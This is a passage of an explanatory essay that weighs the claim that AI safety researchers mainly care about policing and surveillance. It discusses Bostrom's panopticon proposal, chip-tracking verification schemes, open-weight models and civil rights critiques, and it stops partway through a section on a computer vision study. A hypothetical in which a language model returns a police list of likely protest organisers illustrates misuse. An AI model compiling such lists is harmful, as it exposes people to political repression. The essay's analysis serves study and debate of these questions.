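# Are AI safety researchers mainly concerned with policing and surveillance? The claim, its history and the evidence

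## What the claim says and how it can be tested

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers in the field work at universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and the companies that build the most capable models. Their best-known worry is that a future system could escape human control. Since about 2018, critics have tied the field to older worries about the police, the intelligence services and surveillance of ordinary people. The strongest version of the claim is that AI safety researchers are mainly concerned with policing and surveillance, and with the potential of AI systems to advance both.

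That strong claim has no known canonical author, but several people have made different claims that resemble it. Among civil rights arguments, the closest is Chen (2023), *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who traced how a promise of "safety" to Black Americans under President Truman ended in better-organised police bureaucracies. Chen fears that "AI safety" will likewise leave activists with audits and reporting rules while companies go on harvesting data, but does not allege that safety researchers want more policing. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field is building a censor's toolkit, but their evidence concerns censorship and manipulation, and their title includes the word "unintentionally". A commentary called *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought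 Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* does attack the movement's motives, but it alleges a wish to spread progressive ideology. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected other AI researchers' complaints about the field's integrity and found charges of elitism, conflicts of interest and intellectual roots in eugenics, but none of wanting to police people.

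The claim is also ambiguous, because "their potential" can mean either the researchers' potential to help build tools for the police or the potential of AI itself to serve the police, whoever builds it. There is plenty of support for the claim about AI itself, but it doesn't show what AI safety researchers work on. The essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, predicts systems that notice when a person litters or jaywalks, link the offence to that person's government record and alert the authorities in real time. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) adds that states watched people long before AI, but AI sharply cuts the money and labour they need to do it at scale. Several American police departments already use predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Meredith Whittaker,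 president of the messaging app Signal, said in 2023 that "AI is a surveillance technology", a statement that Castro (2023) reports and rejects in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*.

### Motive, use and policy

Taken as a statement about researchers, the claim still comes in three versions.

The claim about motive could mean that safety researchers mainly fear surveillance or that they mainly want it, because the word "concerned" covers both. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes city-wide face recognition and "pre-crime" dashboards as things to resist. The paper supports the statement that safety researchers are concerned with surveillance, but it provides no evidence that they favour it.

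The claim about use is that the methods safety researchers develop mainly serve police forces and intelligence agencies, whatever the researchers intended.

The claim about policy is that the rules safety researchers would like governments to adopt could not work without mass surveillance. People in the field argue about this claim too. One forum post is titled *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*. A commenter was unconvinced and quoted someone working on AI policy who saw no plausible future after human-level AI without either global surveillance or globally centralised power.

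Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing data on whole populations without prior suspicion of the individuals. Targeted surveillance means watching named people because of a specific suspicion. A wiretap on one suspect is targeted, while an archive of every call in the city is mass surveillance, even if nobody listens to most of it. AI makes the distinction harder to maintain because a search aimed at one person can draw on recordings of everyone. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an introductory guide from the safety community, explains that spies once had to identify a person of interest before they could gather anything, whereas an agency with mass recordings and an AI system to search them can choose its target today and go back through that person's past.

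None of the three versions implies another. A researcher concerned only with rogue AI may invent a technique that police find useful, which would support the claim about use but not the claim about motive. Someone who detests surveillance may also propose a treaty that nobody could enforce without it.

### A police analyst asks for a list

The dispute depends on a few technical terms, which one hypothetical case can explain. Suppose a police analyst asks a language model to rank a city's residents by risk.

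The analyst wants to identify the people most likely to be shot in the coming year, so that outreach workers can visit them. The model instead ranks residents by how likely they are to commit a crime. Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its principal intends, where the principal is the person or group whose intentions the system is supposed to follow. Here the analyst is the principal, and alignment has failed because the output is not what the analyst intended.

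The analyst might instead want the names of people likely to organise protests, so that officers can pressure them beforehand. If the model interprets the request correctly and returns an accurate list, alignment has not failed, because the system did what its principal wanted. The problem is the principal's aim, so this is misuse, meaning harm that people deliberately use AI to cause.

Many researchers would define misalignment even more narrowly. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) offers as a first approximation that an AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. On that wording, honestly misunderstanding the outreach request would not make a model misaligned, because it was still trying to do what its user wanted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025),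 a research plan from Google DeepMind, likewise classifies harm that a system causes unknowingly as a "mistake" and reserves "misalignment" for cases where the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Whether the botched outreach list counts as misalignment therefore depends on the definition, but the protest list does not count under any of these narrow definitions.

The protest list may not count as misuse either. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". If the developer has signed a contract that lets the police rank residents, the list is within the developer's intent and the definition does not cover it. Their remaining category, structural risks, covers harms from the interplay of many people and organisations that no change to one person's behaviour or one system would have prevented. The list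 fits that category badly, because the analyst could have prevented the harm by refusing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are not exhaustive, and they wrote them to sort technical remedies, not to assign blame. Still, a scheme centred on the developer's intent has no obvious place for harm that the developer has agreed to, so the critics have a strong case on this point. The plainer definition of misuse given above, which does not mention the developer, can include the protest list.

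The real principal could be the analyst, the chief of police, the city council or the company that trained the model, but not the residents on the list. A broader definition of alignment might include them. Ball and Hackemann quote one by Ji and colleagues, for whom alignment aims to make AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values", and the residents' values presumably include not being ranked for their politics. Ball and Hackemann reply that the methods themselves do not guarantee good values, so everything depends on who defines them. Training that makes a model follow the outreach request more faithfully will, other things being equal, also make it follow the protest request more faithfully. This illustrates the dual-use argument, that the same methods can serve both protective and harmful ends.

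The case also shows how mass and targeted surveillance overlap in practice. The analyst may receive twenty names, but the model had to process data on everyone in the city to produce them.

### What would count as evidence

Surveys, interviews, official research agendas and the research that people choose to publish all provide evidence about the claim about motive. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the most common account of an AI disaster was a takeover by an unaligned system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, groups its priorities under headings that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and loss of control.

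Counting keywords is a poor way to test the claim. Safety papers are full of words like "monitoring", "control" and "oversight", which could easily mislead a reader used to the literature on policing, because the papers usually mean monitoring software. Some proposals do involve watching people, though not as police work. Shah and colleagues want developers to run classifiers that detect users seeking dangerous capabilities, and Casper and Mindermann list monitoring that would identify vulnerable users. Testing the claim therefore requires reading the papers to see who or what is being monitored, and by whom.

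The claim about use can be tested against deployments documented in contracts, procurement records, court filings, and reporting on what an agency actually did with a model. The records need to show that a safety method was used, as when a developer uses alignment training to make a chatbot obey a censor's guidelines. The use of an AI system such as a face-recognition camera is little evidence about alignment research.

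The claim about policy has to be tested differently, by working out what each proposal would require an enforcer to see. A licence for training runs above a certain size would mean inspecting a small number of companies and their data centres, but an inspector could hardly enforce a ban on running certain models at home without looking inside private computers. Supporters of either proposal might say they favour "AI governance", so that label doesn't show how much surveillance they support.

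All three versions are hard to test mostly because of the word "mainly". A few good examples are enough to show that safety researchers are partly concerned with surveillance, and these are easy to find. The community's own answer to the question *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* names several researchers who work primarily on misalignment but regard surveillance as one of the most salient near-term risks. One of them, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, puts the risks of AI-enabled totalitarianism at "at least 10% as important" as the risks he works on. This concern is sincere but, on its face, secondary. More statements like his would strengthen the evidence that researchers are partly concerned with surveillance, but would not show that it is their main concern, because people who make such statements also indicate that they put another risk first.

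Testing whether researchers are "mainly" concerned with policing and surveillance requires a total to compare against, which the weaker claim that they are "partly" concerned with them does not. For motive, this means a list of who belongs to the field. For use, it means choosing what to measure. Measured by number of users, police and intelligence work is very unlikely to be the largest use, since developers apply alignment training to the ordinary chatbots that people consult about recipes and homework. Measured by harm to each person affected, a single secret deployment might outweigh a great many everyday uses, but there is no agreed scale for comparing them. Agencies also keep much of their work classified, so any count of known deployments is a minimum. For policy, one would have to decide whether a fringe proposal counts as much as a bill with sponsors.

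### Who belongs to the AI safety community

For this claim, the AI safety community means the researchers, institutes, funders and company teams who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The related field of AI ethics studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and wrongful arrests after a faulty face match. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathises with the safety side, describes the difference as largely one of emphasis. Safety work focuses on what happens when AI can rival humanity for control, while ethics work focuses on present-day technology. The two groups have quarrelled over attention and money. By Häggström's reading, calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics, and the preliminary studies so far give little sign that publicity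 for safety has deprived ethics of support.

The division shows up in what the two groups publish. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Facial recognition was among the terms that appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers. The safety papers dealt most often with systems that their designers had specified or measured badly, and also dealt at length with the difficulty of understanding what goes on inside a model.

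This is fairly good evidence against the claim about motive, but some of the result comes from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the collections. The ethics papers are the proceedings of two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness. The safety papers come from an earlier dataset, safety labs and individual researchers, and they exclude blog posts, where much of the field's discussion takes place. A study of police cameras presented at one of those conferences would count as ethics, whatever its author thought. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two literatures are growing more alike, with safety papers moving toward ethics, although they caution that AI writing tools may be making all academic prose sound the same.

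The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should be defined by the aim of reducing any harm from AI, rather than by a focus on catastrophe or by the methods of safety engineering. Under this definition, work on privacy and surveillance is AI safety research, and they complain that people in the field often treat it as marginal. Critics outside the field make the same point. Bristow and colleagues note that if "safety" refers only to human extinction, it implies that a biased system used by law enforcement is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 2023 speech by Kamala Harris, then US vice president, as raising the question "safety for whom?" Harris asked whether an abusive partner's threat to release deepfake photographs of a woman was not "existential" for her.

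Few safety researchers study police surveillance under the narrow definition. The wide definition includes far more who do, but most of those it adds study surveillance as a harm, so the larger number may not support the claim about motive.

Company staff are the hardest to classify. A *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that large AI firms were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from current systems. An employee who screens conversations for people trying to build a biological weapon works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI and so belongs to the community. A colleague who looks for credit card fraud probably does not, even if both read users' messages.

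## 2018 to 2023: Does preventing an AI disaster require mass surveillance?

The best evidence for the claim about policy is Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which AI plays only a small part. Bostrom argued that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that only constant surveillance of everyone could prevent it. Critics have treated the paper as a sign of where AI safety leads because Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already written *Superintelligence*, a widely read book on the dangers of advanced AI.

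### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one so far through luck rather than wise policy.

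Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have the weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make a bomb from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not keep the method secret for long, because others would rediscover it. Governments would have to confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and monitor digital communications continuously. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order break down entirely.

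The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

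He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- "Easy nukes" (Type 1): individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction.
- "Safe first strike" (Type 2a): a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause it.
- "Worse global warming" (Type 2b): a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who expect it to be beneficial destroy civilisation by accident.

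Bostrom then looks for ways to make such a world stable, and rejects two as general solutions. Stopping all invention would be so harmful that he counts it as a catastrophe in itself, although slowing particularly dangerous research can buy time. Changing people's motives would achieve little against easy nukes. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to destroy it.

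A simple calculation gives figures in that range. It assumes that the number of people needed to cause a disaster is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten, from one person up to everyone who is willing. Halving the willing group then prevents disaster only if the number needed is more than half the original group. That top factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, so the risk falls by 10 per cent if the whole range covers three factors of ten and by 5 per cent if it covers six.

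That leaves preventive policing, to stop individuals, and global governance, to restrain states. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much more of both.

### The high-tech panopticon

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

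Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is an assumed future price. At that price, monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost roughly $1.1 trillion. This is about 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, and below 1 per cent only if output is adjusted for purchasing power. The difference hardly affects the argument, since Bostrom also expects the system to save money by nearly eliminating many forms of crime.

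Bostrom acknowledges the dangers, and the Orwellian name is deliberate. He warns that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on others, and that people who felt permanently on the record might become guarded and conformist. He "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments and claims only a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. Critics have sometimes missed this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, included some wording that its writer conceded to a commenter was "a little sloppy" on the point.

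Bostrom argues that a black ball might allow only hours or days of warning, so a government that waited for one would be too late to build the panopticon. He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused, and acknowledges that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". If a single misuse of some biotechnology could kill billions, he writes, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because of a constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent" member of the international community. He argues that people should view worldwide surveillance more favourably than they otherwise would, though he doesn't endorse it.

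Even so, the paper supports surveillance against AI much less than its reputation suggests. Bostrom's argument for watching everyone depends on "easy nukes", technologies that let ordinary people kill on an enormous scale with little effort, so it would apply to AI only if AI could be used that way. The paper mainly discusses AI as a possible cause of the "safe first strike" problem. For example, developers might race to build superintelligence, and the leader would have to either launch an unsafe system or lose to someone more reckless. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help with problems of this kind and says it could just as plausibly make them worse.

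Other writers doubted the hypothesis itself. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more able to do great damage, and he warned against basing policy on unlikely extremes. In *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer (2022) argued that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and concluded that worldwide real-time surveillance is currently a bad idea. In *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, Ćirković (2025) proposed mapping dangerous technologies in advance and reducing the number of people who would use them, though Bostrom thought that reducing this number would help only a little.

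### Surveillance as a threat, and as something to redesign

A year before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal, many of the same people had described AI surveillance as a danger. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) classed it as a threat to "political security", alongside propaganda and faked video. The paper had 26 authors, from institutions that included Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. One was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later the head of Anthropic.

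They reasoned that many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make good use of it. AI would lower that cost by picking out important video clips for human agents, or by analysing social networks to identify likely opposition leaders. In one of their fictional scenarios, a man angry about corruption posts rants online and buys smoke bombs for a protest. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace and tells him that a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him, with "99.9% accuracy".

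Brundage and colleagues noted that surveillance tools can be used to catch terrorists or to oppress ordinary citizens, and they expected AI to help security services track attackers. Their research priorities include privacy protection and "monitoring of AI-relevant resources", an early version of the idea that governments should keep track of computing hardware.

Ben Garfinkel, another of the 26, discussed the tension between privacy and security in a 2018 talk to effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and funds much AI safety work. Garfinkel wanted to avoid both creeping authoritarianism and surveillance too weak to stop a catastrophe. He said that most debates treat privacy and security as a direct trade-off, but that better technology could reduce how much of one people must give up for the other.

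Garfinkel compared software to a bomb-sniffing dog. With a perfectly accurate dog, an officer can learn whether a bag contains a bomb without seeing everything else in it, as they would in a hand search. The bag's owner can also hear whether the dog barked, so the officer cannot easily lie about the reason for a search. Garfinkel thought software could similarly examine data so that no human has to, keep a reliable log of each search, and spare people abuses by human analysts, some of whom at the US National Security Agency had looked up partners and former partners.

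Cryptography could go further and let investigators search data without collecting it. Suppose the police think the same person robbed three banks. Traditionally, they would obtain the records of everyone whose phone used the mast near each bank, perhaps tens of thousands of people, and look for a match. Secure multiparty computation calculates a joint result from data that each party keeps secret, so the police would receive only the names that appear in all three sets. Garfinkel believed that Estonia had used a related method to find tax fraud without seeing companies' private accounts.

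The analogy works less well when the software makes mistakes. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction whatever the punishment. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million, and the fictional officer's "99.9% accuracy" means the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would then flag about a thousand innocent people for every real plotter. Garfinkel's partial answer is that the police can measure the error rate of software, which they can rarely do for an officer's hunches.

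Surveillance that intrudes less on each person may also encourage governments and companies to do more of it. *You Still See Me* (2024) examines two privacy techniques: federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' own devices, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Both can leave it unclear who is responsible for collecting the data, which creates opportunities to collect more. Few researchers took up the programme. Seven years after Garfinkel's talk, Barez and colleagues complained that mainstream machine learning research still gave limited attention to technical safeguards of this kind.

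### The critics of longtermism and the libertarians

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once promoted longtermism, thinks safety researchers' moral outlook leads toward extreme measures. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, published in Truthdig, Torres argues that anyone who expects a future of almost unlimited value and judges actions by their total consequences can justify nearly anything that protects that future.

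Torres borrows an example from the mathematician Häggström. A US president learns that someone in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity, but nobody knows who or where that person is. A president who took Bostrom's calculations about future lives literally might conclude that a nuclear attack on all of Germany was worthwhile.

Torres cites Bostrom's surveillance idea as an early warning sign, but grants that nobody in these circles was calling for mass surveillance when the warnings began. The article's later evidence is about force, mainly a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for a treaty that would permit military strikes against countries that might be developing human-level AI. The proposal is alarming, but it involves bombing data centres, not mass surveillance.

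Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that philosophers use repugnant thought experiments to test principles, and that Torres found little evidence of anyone acting on these. People who worry about AI generally expect it soon and don't rely on one-in-a-million chances. The reply is convincing about the German example but less so about the panopticon, because Bostrom listed ubiquitous surveillance among the paper's "policy implications". Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research without explaining how anyone would enforce it. Everyone who wants to stop dangerous AI faces the problem of enforcement, longtermist or not.

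Libertarians concentrated on specific proposals. In *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, an essay in From the New World, Brian Chau attacks *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to report to regulators, and possibly licences. They identified three difficulties: models acquire unexpected abilities, developers cannot easily make them safe once they are in use, and copies spread. Chau considers all three synonyms for freedom.

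The essay doesn't support its title. Chau concedes that a plan directed at AI and hardware companies "at least doesn't include normal users", and the distinction between companies and users is the most important one in the dispute. His better argument is that such rules may not stay directed at companies. He cites social media censorship and predicts that regulators will capture the firms, then deputise them to censor or attack individuals. Anderljung and colleagues didn't propose this, but a regulator might do it.

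Libertarian critics' strongest evidence comes from draft legislation. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* examines the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted. The draft would make it a crime to buy, sell, give away or transport even one high-performance AI chip without the required form. Open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". An administrator could conduct raids and, in an emergency, seize and destroy hardware and software.

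These provisions would apply to ordinary people, and an AI safety group wrote them, but the draft had no sponsor in Congress when Reason described it. SB 1047, the California bill that Reason attacked alongside it, was much narrower. It covered developers of very expensive models and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train one. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

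### What an inspector would have to see

The claim about policy depends on whether dangerous AI will resemble real nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large facilities, or Bostrom's imaginary ones, made of glass and batteries. In an early forum discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one commenter suggested that bottlenecks in hardware manufacturing might make a worldwide surveillance state unnecessary. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Rules about AI differ greatly in how much they cover beyond those data centres.

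| Rule | What the enforcer must see | Whom the enforcer must watch |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the largest training runs | Data-centre chips and records of training | Companies and governments with large clusters |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Who rents enough capacity for a large run, and why | Those customers |
| Registry of every high-end chip | Each sale, gift or movement of a chip | Anyone who owns one, including small firms and universities |
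| Identity checks on users of open models | Who downloads a model, and for what purpose | Everyone who downloads one |
| Ban on running certain models at home | What private computers store or do | Potentially anyone with a suitable computer |

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, Yonadav Shavit worked out in detail how to enforce the first of these rules. His method was meant to let a government, or a rival country, confirm that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips for a forbidden training run.

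Under Shavit's scheme, software built into each data-centre chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove later how it produced the weights. Inspectors retrieve snapshots from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's account. The authorities also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock.

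The inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a secret run uses 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, and each of those chips has saved at least one snapshot of it. The chance that none of 300 randomly chosen chips was used in the run is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A sample of 300 would give them about the same chance whether the country had a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

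Under this scheme, an inspector learns about machines and the organisations that own them. Shavit excluded consumer devices and tried to keep developers' models, data and methods confidential, much as Garfinkel had hoped that inspectors could verify arms agreements without learning military or commercial secrets. Much of the technology did not yet exist, and Shavit presented the scheme partly as a list of engineering problems to solve. But it is a clear counterexample to the claim that preventing dangerous AI must involve mass surveillance, because its chip tracking, though comprehensive, produces no record of what ordinary people say, read or do.

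### Cheaper training and open weights

The counterexample holds only while dangerous models need many chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. If that continued, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would need about 156 after four years and about 10 in under seven years, even without better chips. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it may not apply to every dangerous ability. Still, any fixed limit on computing power will gradually allow more capable models.

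A government could respond by lowering the limit. In 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At around $30,000 each, 16 chips cost about half a million dollars, which almost no household could afford but a small company or a university department could. The draft would also prohibit research that makes superintelligence easier to build, because better methods would undermine the limit on chips. To enforce that ban, inspectors would have to find out what particular scientists are working on. This would be surveillance of people, though closer to targeted surveillance than to a panopticon.

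Verification researchers have also begun to rely on people, not only hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and three depend on personnel, for example through whistleblower programmes. The checks on personnel would mostly affect people who work on large AI projects, since the proposal covers development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips. They warned that the system would need safeguards against abuse and that much of the technology still needed development and testing. Their work has strengthened the case for inspecting large projects since 2023, but it doesn't provide a way to find small ones.

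Open weights create a different problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Shavit's inspectors could find out who trained the model but not who was using it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen what users ask, but nobody can screen a copy on a private computer. A government could still enforce a rule on publishing weights by watching only developers, if the rule applied before release. After release, a government that wanted to prevent every misuse would have to inspect private machines, and the claim about policy would then be largely correct.

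Governments could also police the other things an attacker needs instead of the model. Bostrom himself recommends starting with partial measures like this. For instance, governments could allow only a few closely monitored suppliers to make DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Someone with a dangerous model at home would still have to order the DNA for a pathogen, and the supplier could refuse. This approach is much less useful against cyberattacks, where the attacker may need only the model, a computer and an internet connection.

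## 2020 to 2024: Civil rights critics and the evidence on researchers' priorities

Civil rights critics came to AI safety from earlier disputes about what computer scientists should build for the state. The first big dispute, in 2018, was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was supplying software for it, and several thousand employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war. Some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, though it dropped those pledges in 2025.

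Policing became the issue in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. A group of researchers called the Coalition for Critical Technology wrote an open letter to the publisher Springer Nature about a forthcoming paper from Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania. The university had announced software that it said could predict from a photograph of a face whether the person was likely to be a criminal, with 80 per cent accuracy and no racial bias. More than 2,000 people signed the letter, which asked Springer to withdraw its offer to publish and asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. Springer said it had rejected the paper.

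The signatories' reasoning had more influence than their demands. Records of arrests and convictions show whom the police and courts chose to pursue, so a model trained on those records learns the patterns in those choices. The signatories argued that no gain in accuracy or statistical fairness would fix this, and that publishing such work would give it scientific respectability. Neither protest was about AI safety research, but critics later made a similar argument about the word "safety", saying that improving a harmful practice can help to keep it going.

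### Chen's analogy with police reform

Chen's essay appeared in November 2023, shortly after President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and the British government's AI Safety Summit. Chen thought politicians liked the phrase "safe AI" because it brought together people worried about extinction and people worried about housing, work and civil rights. Chen feared that the phrase would also narrow the choice of remedies, and that a well-funded, well-connected community was increasingly setting the terms of the debate.

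The historical part of the argument comes from Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right*. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this protection as a right to safety from "lawless violence". That wording implied a second category, lawful violence, which officials could commit as long as they followed procedure. Reformers could then object when an officer broke the rules, but they could not easily argue that the rules themselves allowed too much. In Chen's summary, the resulting modernised police bureaucracy helped to swell America's prisons, even though its creators wanted racial equality.

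Chen expects that activists will be able to ask whether a company audited its AI system but will struggle to ask whether it should have collected the data at all.

Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, explains in a short critique, *AI Safety* (2024), how a harmful system might pass such an audit. Deepak P. argues that when governments and companies talk about safety, they mostly mean that software works as expected, resists hackers and causes no visible harm. A system that rejects job applicants for reasons linked to race could meet these conditions if it never explained its decisions, because the applicants would have no evidence to support a complaint. Racist predictive policing could also go ahead with what Deepak P. calls "a veneer of safety".

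In the hypothetical case at the start, the police analyst's list of likely protest organisers would pass easily. The model is accurate, nobody has hacked it, and the people on the list don't know it exists.

Deepak P. exaggerates in saying that safety debates hardly mention making AI more transparent, since working out what happens inside a model is one of the field's largest areas of research. But that research mostly helps developers understand their own systems. It doesn't help a rejected applicant or a protester on a police list unless someone also has a duty to tell them what it finds.

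The best real example for Chen's analogy comes from Los Angeles. In the late 2000s the city's police department launched two programmes, PredPol and LASER, that mined data to predict the sources and locations of future crime. Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It’s time to fight back* reports that backers sold both as reforms that would make the police more accountable and efficient. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, found that a fifth of the people whom LASER labelled "chronic offenders" had no previous contact with the police. Nearly half were Black, although Black people make up less than a tenth of the city's population. Campaigners forced the department to end the programmes in 2019 and 2020, and it immediately started a new one called "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing".

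Inquest also gives a reason to doubt technical fixes. In Virginia, judges who used a risk score in sentencing gave harsher sentences to young and Black defendants than to older and white defendants with the same score. A fairer score wouldn't have solved that problem, because the unfairness came from how the judges used the score.

These cases support the general pattern that the language of reform helps the police acquire new tools, but they are much weaker evidence about AI safety. The Los Angeles programmes promised accountability and efficiency, and most of the researchers who try to make risk scores fairer belong to AI ethics, so if anything the analogy fits that field better than AI safety, the field Chen applied it to.

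The mechanism is also different, because Truman's administration was part of a state that had police forces to modernise, while a government institute that tests whether a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen has no police forces. Safety research would lead to more policing only through a further step, such as a police force buying a system because a safety body has certified it. That could happen, but Chen gives no example of it, and the essay is mostly about companies that profit from data and workers who lose power.

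Audits do not always displace larger demands, either. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition did a kind of audit when it counted who was on the LASER list, and it wanted to abolish the programme.

Libertarians had the opposite complaint. The 2023 essay *AI Alignment and Future Threats* accuses companies, analysts and regulators of worrying about "the wrong things". It argues that the main alignment problem of the past century was restraining state surveillance, power and violence, and that anyone who talks about AI safety should put this first. If that criticism is fair, safety researchers are too little concerned with surveillance, and the strong claim would be wrong.

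### From computer vision research to surveillance patents

The largest study linking AI research to surveillance is about computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the number of papers linked to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Some of that rise reflects the growth of the field.

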